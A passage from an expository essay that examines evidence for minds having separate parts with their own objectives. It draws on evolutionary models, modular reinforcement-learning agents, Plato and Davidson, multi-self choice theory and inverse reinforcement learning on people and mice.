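Harmful mutations may be another reason for separate parts. In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, the economists Bisin and Iantchev (2010) compared the growth of two populations that accumulate such mutations, one of unitary agents and one of modular agents. Every agent has three modules. In a unitary agent, all three connect directly to one another, so a mutation in any of them changes what the agent does. In a modular agent, two modules with no direct connection to each other each recommend an action, and the third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own preferred action.

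In the modular design, a fault in any one module usually doesn't change the agent's action. If one adviser goes wrong, the third module follows the other adviser. If the third module goes wrong, the advisers still agree, so the action is the same whichever one it follows.

To find out how much this helps, Bisin and Iantchev track the number of agents of each age with each combination of mutations. A matrix converts one period's numbers into the next period's, and its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the population eventually multiplies each period. Every entry in the modular design's matrix is at least as large as the matching entry in the unitary design's, because a mutation that doesn't affect behaviour doesn't reduce survival or the number of offspring. Bisin and Iantchev prove that the modular population grows strictly faster in a stable environment, even if both designs use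 the same amount of energy.

The advantage is small when mutations are rare. Suppose an undamaged agent leaves 1.03 offspring and one agent in 10,000 acquires a harmful mutation each generation. Even if every mutation were fatal, the population would multiply by 1.03 × 0.9999 per generation, so complete protection would add only about 0.01% more offspring per generation. Over 10,000 generations, this could make the protected population about 2.7 times as large as its rival. But if the modular design reduced the number of offspring by 0.02% for some other reason, the advantage would disappear.

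Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary design uses more energy but responds to environmental changes that the modular design can't detect. If the modular design is precise enough, the modular population still grows faster, because its lower energy use and resistance to mutations make up for the changes it misses. If the modular design is very imprecise, the unitary population grows faster.

Their numerical example shows how conflict can spread through a modular population. In a stable environment, 63% of agents end up with modules that favour different actions, yet almost all agents still take the best action. Selection fails to remove the conflict, rather than favouring it, because a conflict that does not change an agent's action does not reduce its fitness.

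When the environment instead alternates between two states every generation, 78% of agents have conflicting modules, and between 45% and 90% take a suboptimal action in any generation. Bisin and Iantchev argue that this conflict is useful because some agents already suit the next environment or need fewer mutations to suit it. Their example supports this only weakly. An agent suited to the first environment leaves 1.03 offspring there and about 0.989 in the second, while an agent that takes an intermediate action leaves about 1.009 in both. Over two generations, both lines of descent grow by a factor of about 1.019, so the share of agents using each strategy depends mainly on mutation and on the maximum number of mutations that an agent can survive.

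The two advisers disagree because mutations have changed their recommendations, whereas Hunger and Thirst disagree because one is responsible for food and the other for water. Bisin and Iantchev suggest that advisers could represent emotional and cognitive systems in the brain, but their model doesn't give the two advisers different jobs. Some other economists had explained multiple selves as adaptations to particular choices that early humans faced. Bisin and Iantchev's argument applies to any choice, so it can't predict which selves to expect in a person.

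### What a single combined drive can explain

A single objective can explain, without separate parts, why food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward is the fall in Keramati and Gutkin's combined drive, and food reduces that drive more when the animal is hungrier.

The reward also makes the animal avoid risk. Suppose it is short of four units of food and has no other need, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, so that its drive is the square of the shortfall. Two units of food reduce the drive from 16 to 4, which gives a reward of 12. A coin toss between nothing and four units gives a reward of either 0 or 16, an average of 8. The animal therefore prefers the certain two units, although the toss provides the same amount of food on average.

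With these constants, thirst also reduces the reward for food, so the two needs can seem to compete for control even though one learner handles both. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments in which animals' needs suppressed one another in this way. Researchers have modelled these experiments with a single drive.

Keramati and Gutkin also used their model to explain how animals prepare for needs that have not yet arisen. In an earlier experiment, animals received an injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. The ethanol lowered their body temperature at first, but over eight days this effect gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

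In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, a cue appeared before an agent's temperature dropped, and the agent could either warm itself at the cue or do nothing. Warming temporarily moved its temperature away from the setpoint but reduced the much larger drop that followed. This earned more discounted reward over the next 24 hours than doing nothing, so the agent learned to do it. The model also predicts that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. In some rival theories, such preparation is purely reflexive, so an experiment could distinguish them from the model.

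Needs can also affect one another. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of fever, which moves body temperature away from its normal level but helps the body fight an infection. A learner that minimises a combined drive over a long period can accept the fever in order to recover faster. If separate modules controlled temperature and infection, one would act to lower the fever while the other acted to maintain it.

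### One network against four

Giving parts of an agent different objectives may help it learn, even when its designer wants only good performance on one task. Merel and colleagues describe controllers that can learn a task from less experience when other parts of the same system learn to predict future sensory data.

Zack Dulberg and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether the same could be true of bodily needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, they placed a simulated agent on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. The agent had an internal level for each resource. It started in the centre with every level at 0.5, and had to raise each level to a setpoint of 5 and keep it there. At each step it moved one square, gained whatever the new square provided, and lost 0.004 from every level. Without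 new supplies, a level of 5 would run out in 1,250 steps.

The agent could see only the nine squares around it. Resources never ran out, but a square three squares from the richest point provided only about 1% as much as that point. The agent therefore had to explore to find anything useful. It also had to learn while its levels were falling, because each run was a single episode of 30,000 steps.

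Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs:

| | Single learner | Modular learner |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One | Four, one for each need |
| Hidden units in each network | 1,024 | 500 |
| Total trainable parameters | About 1.09 million | About 1.09 million |
| Input to each network | Nearby resources and all four levels | The same |
| Reward | Fall in the combined drive | Fall in the drive for one need |
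| Choice of action | Highest action value | Highest sum of the four action values |

Each network was a deep Q-network, which estimates action values by Q-learning. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.5 for both designs because it gave the single learner its best results. This low factor gives a time horizon of only about two steps. It may also have kept the modular learner from getting stuck between goals, as Laroche and colleagues' Pac-Man player did at a higher discount factor.

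Dulberg and colleagues first varied how much the agents explored at random. At the shortest setting, an agent took random actions only 1% of the time almost from the start. At the longest, it began by acting entirely at random and dropped to 1% over 10,000 steps. They scored each agent by adding up how far its four levels were from their setpoints and averaging this total over the second half of the run. The single learner did better with longer exploration. The modular learner did about equally well at every setting, and with almost no random exploration it matched or beat the best single learners.

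In the second test, both designs gradually reduced their random exploration over the first 5,000 steps. The modular learner stabilised its four levels sooner than the single learner, which overshot the setpoints. Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value new to both designs. Across 50 runs of each design, the single learner's other three levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover, while the modular learner continued to control its other three levels well.

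### Architecture or reward?

The second test changed more than the architecture. If the fixed level stayed in the combined drive, its distance of 15 units from its setpoint greatly reduced the single learner's reward for meeting any other need. Suppose another level is two units below its setpoint, the agent halves this shortfall, and the remaining two levels are exactly right. Before the change, the combined drive falls from 4 to 1 and the single learner earns a reward of 3. Afterwards, the drive falls from about 225.04 to 225.00, so the same improvement earns about 0.03. A module responsible for that need earns 3 in both cases.

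The single learner may therefore have failed because its reward had almost vanished, rather than because it had only one network. The other possible explanation, which favours separate modules, is that a network whose reward never depended on the fourth level could learn to give that input little weight, while the single learner's reward always depended on it.

A control could separate the two explanations. In the modular learner, each need's drive is the square of its distance from the setpoint. A single network could receive the fall in the sum of those squares as its reward, which would equal the four modules' rewards combined. An unusual level of the fourth need would then leave the rewards for the other needs unchanged. If the modular learner still recovered better, the advantage would come from its separate networks.

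The exploration result needs a different control, in which four networks all receive the same combined reward. This would show how much of the benefit comes from having several networks and how much from giving each its own need. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules provide exploration for one another, but four networks might also explore better than one simply because they start with different random estimates. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes ensembles, groups of policies or value functions that can help a learner adapt to new tasks without forgetting old ones. In one such method, bootstrapped DQN, several value functions learn from different samples of experience without needing separate objectives.

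### From simulated agents to multiple selves

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the group's work to simulations with various environments, including some that changed over time, and different numbers of needs. Modular agents again explored without outside encouragement and coped well with change. They also kept their levels stable as the number of conflicting needs increased. After further analysis, the group attributed the last two advantages to better exploration and more efficient representations inside the networks.

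Dividing needs among modules plausibly makes representation more efficient, which may also have helped the small specialists in Humphrys's house robot. Each module in the 2022 experiment received every input but had to learn only what mattered to one need. As needs are added, the number of combinations a single learner might have to distinguish grows much faster than the number of needs.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* also suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves. This is a much larger claim. Evolution might have encouraged exploration in other ways, for instance by making new places rewarding or behaviour more random. The simulations compared only two designs, both built by the researchers, and included no selection process that could have produced a third. Bisin and Iantchev's model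 does include selection, but it too starts with two ready-made designs.

Even the modular agents had one purpose, in the sense that the researchers in the 2022 experiment judged them by a single score that added up the deviations of all four levels. An agent that kept three levels perfect and let the fourth collapse would have scored badly. Like Livnat and Pippenger's analysis, the experiment therefore supports the idea that separate objectives can be a good way to pursue one overall objective. It gives no reason to think that the agent as a whole lacks a utility function.

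A single learner can also manage several needs. The agent in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, for example, learned where to find two resources in an unfamiliar environment. The paper also describes an earlier study in which an agent rewarded simply for capturing food did not learn to regulate its internal state, because the reward ignored the body's condition. A combined drive can correct that problem without extra learners.

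In the 2022 experiment, each resource affected only one level, which made the work easy to divide. The modular design would have a harder time if meeting one need temporarily worsened another, as happens with fever. A single learner that looked far enough ahead might then do better, particularly if it had enough computing power to track all the needs together.

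## What would show that a mind has parts

A single learner can manage several needs as well as a set of specialised parts can, so a claim that a particular mind has parts needs evidence from that mind. The oldest argument of this kind starts from inner conflict. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether people learn, get angry and desire food with three different parts of the soul, or with the whole soul each time.

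### A thirsty person who refuses to drink

Socrates begins with the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. If it seems to, it must be more than one thing. When a man stands still but moves his hands and head, part of him is at rest and part is moving. A top that spins on one spot is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference. Socrates finds the principle obvious but adopts it as a hypothesis, and accepts that he must give up everything he concludes from it if it turns out to be false.

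His next premise is that wanting something and rejecting it are opposites, like pulling and pushing. He adds that thirst by itself is a desire for drink, not for good drink. If thirst were a desire for good drink, thirst alone could explain why someone refuses bad water, and nothing else in the soul would have to oppose it.

Plato points out that some thirsty people refuse to drink. Something in them urges them to drink, and something that comes from reasoning forbids it. He holds that one thing cannot act in opposite ways in the same respect at the same time, so the two must be different, and the soul has at least two parts, reason and appetite. He compares the person to an archer, who pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it with the other.

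Plato argues for a third part, spirit, with the story of Leontius, who noticed corpses at a place of execution. He wanted to look but was also disgusted. He covered his head for a while, then ran up to the bodies and angrily told his eyes to take their fill. Since his anger opposed his desire, Plato concludes that anger does not belong to appetite. He argues that it does not belong to reason either, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

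The principle that opposed desires always require separate parts may produce more parts than Plato wants. He puts hunger and thirst together in appetite, but when Minsky's animal has food to the north and water to the south, hunger draws it north and thirst draws it the opposite way. By this principle, appetite would have to be divided too.

### Holding two desires and satisfying them

A single agent can weigh opposing reasons. Suppose a drink from a muddy pool is worth 6 to a thirsty animal, and the illness it would probably cause is worth −8. A single planner adds the two numbers, gets −2 and refuses the drink. As with the spinning top, the opposites apply in different respects, since the water is attractive as a drink and unattractive as a cause of illness.

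Barry and Nally's *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV* develops a related objection by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Nobody can both drink and not drink, but it doesn't follow that nobody can want both. Plato's principle concerns opposites that can't exist together in one thing without parts, while his example seems to involve desires that merely can't both be satisfied. The argument is invalid if "opposites" means different things in the principle and the example. If it means the same thing in both, Plato still has to show that a soul without parts couldn't hold both desires.

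Comparing desires to pushes and pulls doesn't help show that a mind has parts. Barry and Nally describe a simple body on which two equal forces act in opposite directions. The body stays where it is, without contradiction.

Barry and Nally offer Plato a different defence. Part of wanting to do something is being disposed to do it, other things being equal. If other things were equal, someone who wanted both to drink and not to drink would do both when the opportunity arose, which is impossible. Real people avoid the contradiction because one desire can block the other. But Barry and Nally argue that other things are always equal in a soul without parts, so a soul that holds both desires must have parts.

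Even if this defence succeeds, it shows only that the soul has some internal structure. The planner at the muddy pool has structure too, since it stores two numbers and adds them, but neither number has preferences of its own. Barry and Nally do not claim that Plato's parts are agents.

In *You are both one self and many selves*, Roelofs distinguishes a persona, such as a personality or a set of values that emerges from mental processes, from the substrate that makes those processes possible. Inner conflict may show that someone has several personas, but Roelofs thinks they conflict within a single substrate.

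### Acting against one's own judgement

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), agreed that opposed reasons do not require separate parts. On his account, a person has to bring the competing reasons together in the same part of the mind to judge what is best, all things considered. He thought parts were necessary to explain cases where the person then acts against that judgement.

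Davidson adapts an example from Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that it won't hurt anyone. On the way home, he realises that it may be sticking out, so he gets off his tram and returns the branch to the path. Each action is reasonable given what he believes and wants at the time.

Suppose he believes he should do whatever he judges best, and decides that going back is not worth the time and trouble, but goes back anyway. His desire to move the branch was first a reason for going back, which he considered and found too weak. The desire then caused him to ignore his principle, although it was no reason to reject the principle. Davidson calls this a mental cause that is not a reason for its effect. Wishful thinking is a simpler case, in which wanting something to be true makes a person believe it, although the wish is no evidence for the belief.

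Such causes are hard to explain. If the desire acts only as a physical force, its effect is no more irrational than a sneeze, but if it acts as a reason, the effect seems rational. Davidson modelled these causes on the way people influence one another. Someone who wants a neighbour to visit her garden might grow a beautiful flower. The neighbour comes to see the flower, so the wish caused the visit but was not the neighbour's reason for coming.

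Davidson proposes that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, even within one person, if the mind has partly independent divisions. He places a boundary wherever this happens. Each division must be more consistent than the mind as a whole, but divisions may share beliefs and desires, and none has to contain "a little agent".

He recognised a difficulty with this proposal. People work out what someone believes and wants by assuming that most of it makes sense together. The more inconsistency they find, the less confident they can be that they have the person's beliefs right. But if they explain the inconsistency too well, it starts to look like a hidden form of rationality.

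Davidson denies that every mental cause of this kind makes a person irrational, because such causes can also be beneficial. For example, a smoker who decides to rid herself of her craving has reasons for doing so, but none of them come from the craving.

### Little agents inside the agent

Henden's *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* gives a simpler explanation of the flower example. The gardener's wish is not the neighbour's reason because it influences the neighbour indirectly, through the flower. The man's desire to move the branch could also act indirectly, by making him ignore his principle, and this could happen in an undivided mind. Henden also thinks Davidson's puzzle depends on two meanings of "reason". A reason can motivate an action without being good enough, by the person's own standards, to justify it.

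Critics whom Henden discusses also argue that Davidson's partition doesn't explain weak-willed acts, because if a part is whatever causes an irrational effect, every such act involves a part by definition. Henden accepts that the partition explains nothing, though he doesn't think Davidson meant it as a causal explanation.

The philosopher Sebastian Gardner treats the mind's parts as lasting clusters of beliefs and desires, each built around a goal such as pleasure or achievement. The pleasure cluster might strengthen a desire for another drink. Henden replies that another cluster could strengthen the desire to stay sober in the same way, so the clusters don't explain why the person takes the drink.

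The philosopher David Pears treats the parts as rational agents that plan and manipulate one another. The part that wants a drink might deliberately prevent a cautionary thought from influencing the rest of the mind. This would explain why the person does nothing to stop herself, but it invites the homunculus objection, named after the little person such theories seem to put inside the head. If the rational part gives in against its own judgement, it is weak-willed too, so the theory has to divide it into further parts and explain their weakness in turn.

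The regress stops if each part is too simple to have the problem it helps to explain. Minsky's parts meet this condition because each one is mindless. A part called Hunger that only estimates how much food each action will bring also meets it, because it has no judgement of its own to act against. A part clever enough to deceive the others could have the original problem itself.

Henden thinks several familiar mechanisms explain weakness of will without dividing the mind into parts. An attractive feature of a drink may catch someone's attention and strengthen her desire for it without changing her judgement. A reward may become more tempting as it gets closer. A smoker who is trying to quit may accept a cigarette because it ends the discomfort of being torn. Ainslie likewise explains self-control without a separate faculty of will. John Heil also argued that other models can account for irrationality,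 but Amen defends Davidson against him in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*.

### How many rankings can explain a person's choices?

Economists have studied this question by looking only at choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider someone who chooses one option from every possible menu. A single ranking explains all these choices if and only if the person's choice from a menu never changes when options they didn't choose are removed.

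A diner chooses chicken when the menu has steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. No utility function over the three dishes fits both choices, because chicken would need the higher utility in the first case and steak in the second. Two rankings do fit, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. But the diner may have only one objective, good food. He may take frog's legs as a sign of a skilled kitchen and expect a better steak there.

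In another of their examples, two motives conflict. A person tries to be as moral as possible, but if the most moral option would leave them too badly off, they give up on morality and choose the most selfish option. Here are some invented numbers for donations to charity:

| Option | Moral value | Selfish value |
|---|---|---|
| Give a month's pay | 9 | 1 |
| Give a day's pay | 6 | 4 |
| Give nothing | 2 | 8 |

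Suppose the person will not accept a selfish value below 3. If they can give either a day's pay or nothing, they give a day's pay. If they can also give a month's pay, that is the most moral option, but its selfish value is only 1, so they switch to the selfish ranking and give nothing. No utility function over the three options can explain both choices, but two selves with fixed objectives and a fixed rule can.

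A small change to the rule removes the reversal. Suppose the person chooses the most moral option whenever some option meets a minimum moral standard, and the most selfish option otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that a single ranking produces the same choices. It lists the options that meet the standard first, in order of moral value, and then the rest in order of selfish value. Someone can therefore feel torn between two motives and still choose as a person with one ranking would.

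Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among *N* options. If *b* is an option that the person does not choose from the full menu, each of the other *N* − 1 options can have its own ranking, with that option first and *b* second. When the person chooses an option other than *b*, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. When they choose *b*, some option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option first puts *b* ahead of everything else on the menu.

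The rankings can be very implausible as descriptions of selves. If *b* is chicken, the proof gives the diner two rankings. One puts steak first, then chicken, then frog's legs, and the other reverses that order. The reversed ranking explains why he chooses chicken when there are no frog's legs, but it describes a self that likes frog's legs best, even though the diner turned them down when they were available.

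A diner choosing among three options can show 24 possible patterns of choice. A single ranking can produce only six of them, but two rankings can explain all 24, so the claim that the diner has two selves rules out none of them.

The same claim rules out far more patterns of choice when there are more options. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and any given pair of rankings allows at most two choices from each menu. Even counting every pair of rankings, two selves could explain fewer than one in 10³⁷⁰ of the possible patterns. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of patterns that fewer than *N* − 1 rankings can explain approaches zero as the number of options, *N*, grows. They consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

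But the number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices does not measure the number of parts in their mind. If someone always orders the second-cheapest wine on menus drawn from 16 wines, explaining their choices takes four rankings, although the habit is easy to describe. If a voter always chooses the middle candidate on a left-to-right scale, and there are 100 possible candidates, it takes between 41 and 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed rationales, which the voter balances every time, may explain these choices better. Their method cannot represent this balancing because it applies only one ranking to each menu.

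### When the combining rule is known

*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that a multi-self model typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited, even if a researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine.

A model with more selves can explain more inconsistencies in a person's choices. In a working-paper version of *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), Ambrus and Rozen count a person's departures from a single ranking as mistakes. Under one additional assumption about how the selves' preferences are combined, they find that five selves per mistake are almost always enough to explain the choices. A person who made ten mistakes would then need at most about fifty selves.

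Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. An economist studying a household can get this by counting its members, but someone studying a mind has no such count to start from. If they choose the number that best fits the observed choices, the good fit is not evidence for that number.

The result concerns rules under which a self's influence can depend on the menu, as it does for the donor. Harsanyi's weighted sum, with fixed weights and utilities, instead gives each option one total utility, however many selves it includes, so it can never produce the diner's reversal. This model is easy to refute, but it makes the same predictions as a single utility function.

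### One utility function for any behaviour

The claim that an agent has a single utility function can be just as hard to refute. For any agent, we can define a function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does at each step, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises its expected utility, whatever it does. Under this function, Minsky's animal, which walks between food and water until it collapses, gets a utility of 1, and would have got 0 if it had stayed to eat a meal.

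Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, so having such a function does not show that an agent pursues a goal in the ordinary sense. Even the victim of a money pump, who pays to end up with the item it started with, can count as a maximiser, because paying to get the item back is a different history from simply keeping it.

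The diner's reversal disappears in the same way if "steak from a menu with frog's legs" and "steak from a menu without them" count as different outcomes. Whether one utility can explain a choice therefore depends on which variables the utility may include. A utility that depends only on how much food and water an animal gets, and increases with both, is easy to test. It is wrong if the animal understands its options and takes less of both when it could have more.

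### Two selves or one tempted agent

Economists have built both kinds of model for self-control. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer describe a single agent who finds some options tempting and pays a mental cost to resist them. Let *u*(*x*) be the value of option *x* when there is nothing to resist, and *v*(*x*) its temptation. The value of a menu M is

U(M) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima are over the options in M. The agent chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*, and the cost of self-control is the gap between the greatest temptation available and the temptation of the chosen option.

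Suppose a student can spend the evening working or playing. Working has a *u* of 5 and a *v* of 0.5, while playing has a *u* of 3 and a *v* of 2. She works, because *u* + *v* is 5.5 for working and 5 for playing, but the evening is worth only 5.5 − 2 = 3.5 to her. If she couldn't play, it would be worth 5.5 − 0.5 = 5. She would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to have her games locked away, even though she won't play them. Someone who cared only about what she ended up doing would give up nothing.

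In the dual-self model of Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, a patient long-run self interacts with a series of short-run selves. All of them value present experiences in the same way, but only the long-run self also cares about the future. It can change what a short-run self does, but this self-control reduces its utility. Suppose working gives the student 1 unit of immediate pleasure, playing gives her 4, and self-control takes away half a unit of utility for every unit of pleasure she gives up. Working is then worth 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and playing, which needs no self-control, is worth 3. She works, and again she would give up as much as 1.5 units to have the games locked away.

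The agreement is not a coincidence. If *s*(*x*) is the immediate pleasure of an option and *c* is the cost of giving up one unit of it, the long-run self values *x* at

u(x) − c[max s(y) − s(x)] = u(x) + c s(x) − max c s(y).

This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula with *v* equal to *c* times *s*, so the two models make the same predictions about every choice from a menu or between menus. Fudenberg and Levine think their model fits the brain's modular structure, if only crudely, but the choices give no reason to prefer it. Its predictions also come from solving a single decision problem.

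The predictions differ if the effort of self-control grows more than proportionally with the pleasure forgone. Suppose this effort subtracts 0.2 times the square of that pleasure from an option's *u*. Working is then worth 5 − 0.2 × 9 = 3.2, so the student still works. Now add a party with a *u* of 1 and 6 units of immediate pleasure. Working falls to 5 − 0.2 × 25 = 0, playing is worth 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.2, and the party is worth 1. The student now plays, although she would work if there were no party. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would still work, because adding an option doesn't change how the others rank by *u* + *v*.

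Fudenberg and Levine's basic model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, but Fudenberg and Levine argue for relaxing those axioms to explain why people find temptation harder to resist when their minds are busy. Evidence of this effect would favour a different cost of self-control than the axioms allow, but it would not favour a second self, since a single agent could have the same cost.

### Making the claim testable

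A claim that a mind has parts is testable when the parts are few compared with the options, each part's objective is fixed in advance and stays the same on every menu, and the rule for combining the objectives is also stated in advance. The donor model meets these conditions once its numbers are fixed, and its predictions could fail. For example, if hardship raises the lowest acceptable selfish value from 3 to 5, the model predicts that the person will no longer give a day's pay, even when the only alternative is to give nothing.

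Passing this test would support a model with two objectives, but a single planner could follow the same rule. Evidence for separate parts has to come from changing one suspected part and leaving the others alone. The animal that walked north did so because Hunger's and Thirst's values added up to 5 for north and 4 for south. Thirst contributed nothing to the total for north and 3 to the total for south, so doubling only Thirst's values would change the totals to 5 and 7, and the animal should turn south. A planner that stored only the totals would have no separate values for water to double.

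An intervention like Richman and colleagues' stimulation of thirst neurons in mice can show at most that an animal stores the values of food and water separately. It leaves open whether thirst makes any forecasts. Changing a forecast would be more informative. Suppose one path leads to both berries and a spring, and the experimenter changes only Thirst's forecast so that it represents the path as flooded. If Hunger has its own forecast, the animal should avoid the path when it is thirsty but still take it when it is hungry. An animal that plans with a single map would avoid the path in both cases.

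An animal that treated a path as flooded for one purpose and dry for another would be inconsistent as a whole but consistent within each part, as Davidson's account of a divided mind requires. A single planner could still produce this behavior if it used different memories when the animal was hungry and when it was thirsty. To rule that out, the experimenter could disable the machinery that plans routes to water and see whether the animal can still plan a new route to food, then do the reverse. If the animal can still do each kind of planning without the other, the two do not depend on one shared planner.

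## Predicting choices with one utility or several

Experimenters can rarely disable one part of a mind without affecting the rest, so most comparisons of single-objective and multi-objective models rely on ordinary behaviour. Researchers fit each model to some of a subject's choices, then check how well it predicts the others.

### What a fair comparison requires

Many of these studies score a model by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice the subject made, averaged over all the choices. A model that gives every actual choice a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, and one that gives 0.9 scores −0.11, so scores nearer to zero are better. Testing on new data lowers the score of a model whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, were fitted to chance patterns in the old data.

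A model with several objectives can still look better than it is when it is compared with a weak alternative. Suppose a mouse always walks down a corridor to a water port, drinks, and walks back to its nest. A model with one fixed reward for each place must make the same prediction at a junction whichever way the mouse is going, so it can do no better than give each direction a probability of 0.5. A model that switches from a water reward to a nest reward after each drink predicts every step, but a model with one objective and a memory of whether the mouse has drunk does too. The switching model predicts better than the fixed-reward model because it has a memory, and its second objective may contribute nothing.

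A fair comparison should therefore meet at least four conditions:

- Equal information: both models can use the same history and the same facts about the subject's body.
- Equal flexibility: the models have similar numbers of parameters, or the researchers include a control that has the extra parameters without the extra objectives.
- Untouched test data: researchers do not use the test data to choose settings, such as the number of objectives.
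- Transfer: objectives fitted in one situation also predict behaviour in another.

### From behaviour to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all behaviour equally good. Researchers narrow the possibilities by assuming that subjects usually, but not always, take the better action. If Q(a) is the value of action *a*, its probability is

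P(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(b),

where the sum covers every available action *b*. If north has a value of 2 and south a value of 1, the animal goes north 73% of the time. A computer then searches for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

The modular form of the method gives each task its own reward and discount factor, and adds up the tasks' values before applying this formula. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, used it to study 25 people walking through a virtual room in a headset. The room contained a path, blue spheres as targets and red cubes as obstacles. The researchers asked people to only follow the path, follow it while avoiding obstacles, follow it while collecting targets, or do all three. Each person completed four trials under each instruction, with a new layout every time.

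In the model, an object with reward *r* and discount factor γ adds rγ^d to the value of a step that ends *d* steps from it. When people did all three tasks, the average rewards, after rescaling, were 0.18 for targets, −0.42 for obstacles and 0.40 for the path. The average discount factors were 0.77, 0.68 and 0.94, respectively. An obstacle therefore subtracts 0.29 from the value of a step that ends one step from it, but only 0.06 at five steps. A point on the path adds 0.37 at one step and 0.29 at five.

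The full model has six parameters for each person and instruction. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to three trials, or about 300 decisions, and tested them on the fourth. They measured the average angle between the direction the model chose and the direction the person took, which would be about 90° for random guesses:

| Model | Path | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
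| Single learner without modules | 53.9° | 53.4° | 59.9° | 51.1° |
| Modules that share a discount factor of 0.99 | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| Modules with rewards set to 1, 0 or −1 | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
| Full modular model | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |

The single learner looks like a poor representative of single-objective models. It did about as badly when people had only a path to follow, so its errors can't come mainly from ignoring a conflict between tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute its errors to having to distinguish so many situations with so little data.

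The model whose modules share one discount factor is a better rival. Adding up values with one discount factor is equivalent to maximising one summed reward, except that the model assumes the person walks straight to each object. The full model beat this rival by only about 0.2° in the first two conditions, but by 1.6° with targets and by 4.0° with all three tasks. The standard errors are about 1°, so separate time horizons seem to improve predictions when people do all three tasks. But the full model has three more parameters, and the researchers tried only three shared factors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.99), each applied to everyone. A model with one shared factor fitted to each person would need only four parameters and might reduce the full model's advantage.

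Zhang and colleagues also tested whether estimates from simpler trials carried over to trials with all the tasks at once. They estimated the target reward from the trials with a path and targets, and the obstacle reward from the trials with a path and obstacles. After rescaling, these averaged 0.177 and 0.415, almost the same as the 0.180 and 0.422 estimated from the trials with all the tasks. The discount factors also matched closely. This suggests that each task has a stable value, at least when the instructions include it; the estimates for irrelevant tasks were unstable. A single reward that counted each target and obstacle would also be stable, so the result is stronger evidence that the tasks' values are added together than that there are separate agents.

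### Mice whose rewards change

In the virtual room, each person's rewards stayed fixed during a trial. A model of animals that get thirsty, drink and tire may need rewards that change. The main test of such models has been an experiment in which Rosenberg and colleagues let ten thirsty mice explore a dark maze for seven hours. The maze has 127 locations, one with a water port. At each location, a mouse can stay, turn left, turn right or reverse.

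Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the mouse's reward as a weighted sum of "goal maps", each of which gives every location a value. With two maps, the reward at location *s* and time *t* is

r(s, t) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s).

The maps u₁ and u₂ stay fixed while the weights α₁ and α₂ drift smoothly. For runs of 20 steps, two maps and their weights have 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 parameters, compared with 127 for one fixed map. Because the weights must change smoothly, the effective number of free parameters is lower than 294.

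The team used a clustering program to select 200 similar runs, then fitted the model to 160 and tested it on the other 40. One map gave high reward to the water port and the other to home. The weight on water started high and fell, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding. A third map repeated the water map. In a second group of mice, which were not short of water and had no port, the method found a home map and an "explore" map with rewards at many places in the maze.

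Ashwood and colleagues report a large improvement over two methods with fixed rewards, but neither method could represent a mouse that walks to water and then home, for the same reason that the fixed reward could not in the corridor example. The researchers also chose the number of maps and other settings by their score on held-out runs, apparently the same runs they used for the final comparison. The study shows that if a mouse's reward depends only on location, that reward changes over time. A single objective that also depends on whether the mouse has already drunk could make the same prediction.

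Other researchers replaced the gradual drift with abrupt switches. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) proposed a set of rewards with one active at a time. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, added history dependence by letting the chance of switching depend on the mouse's location, and the reward depend on its previous location as well as its current one.

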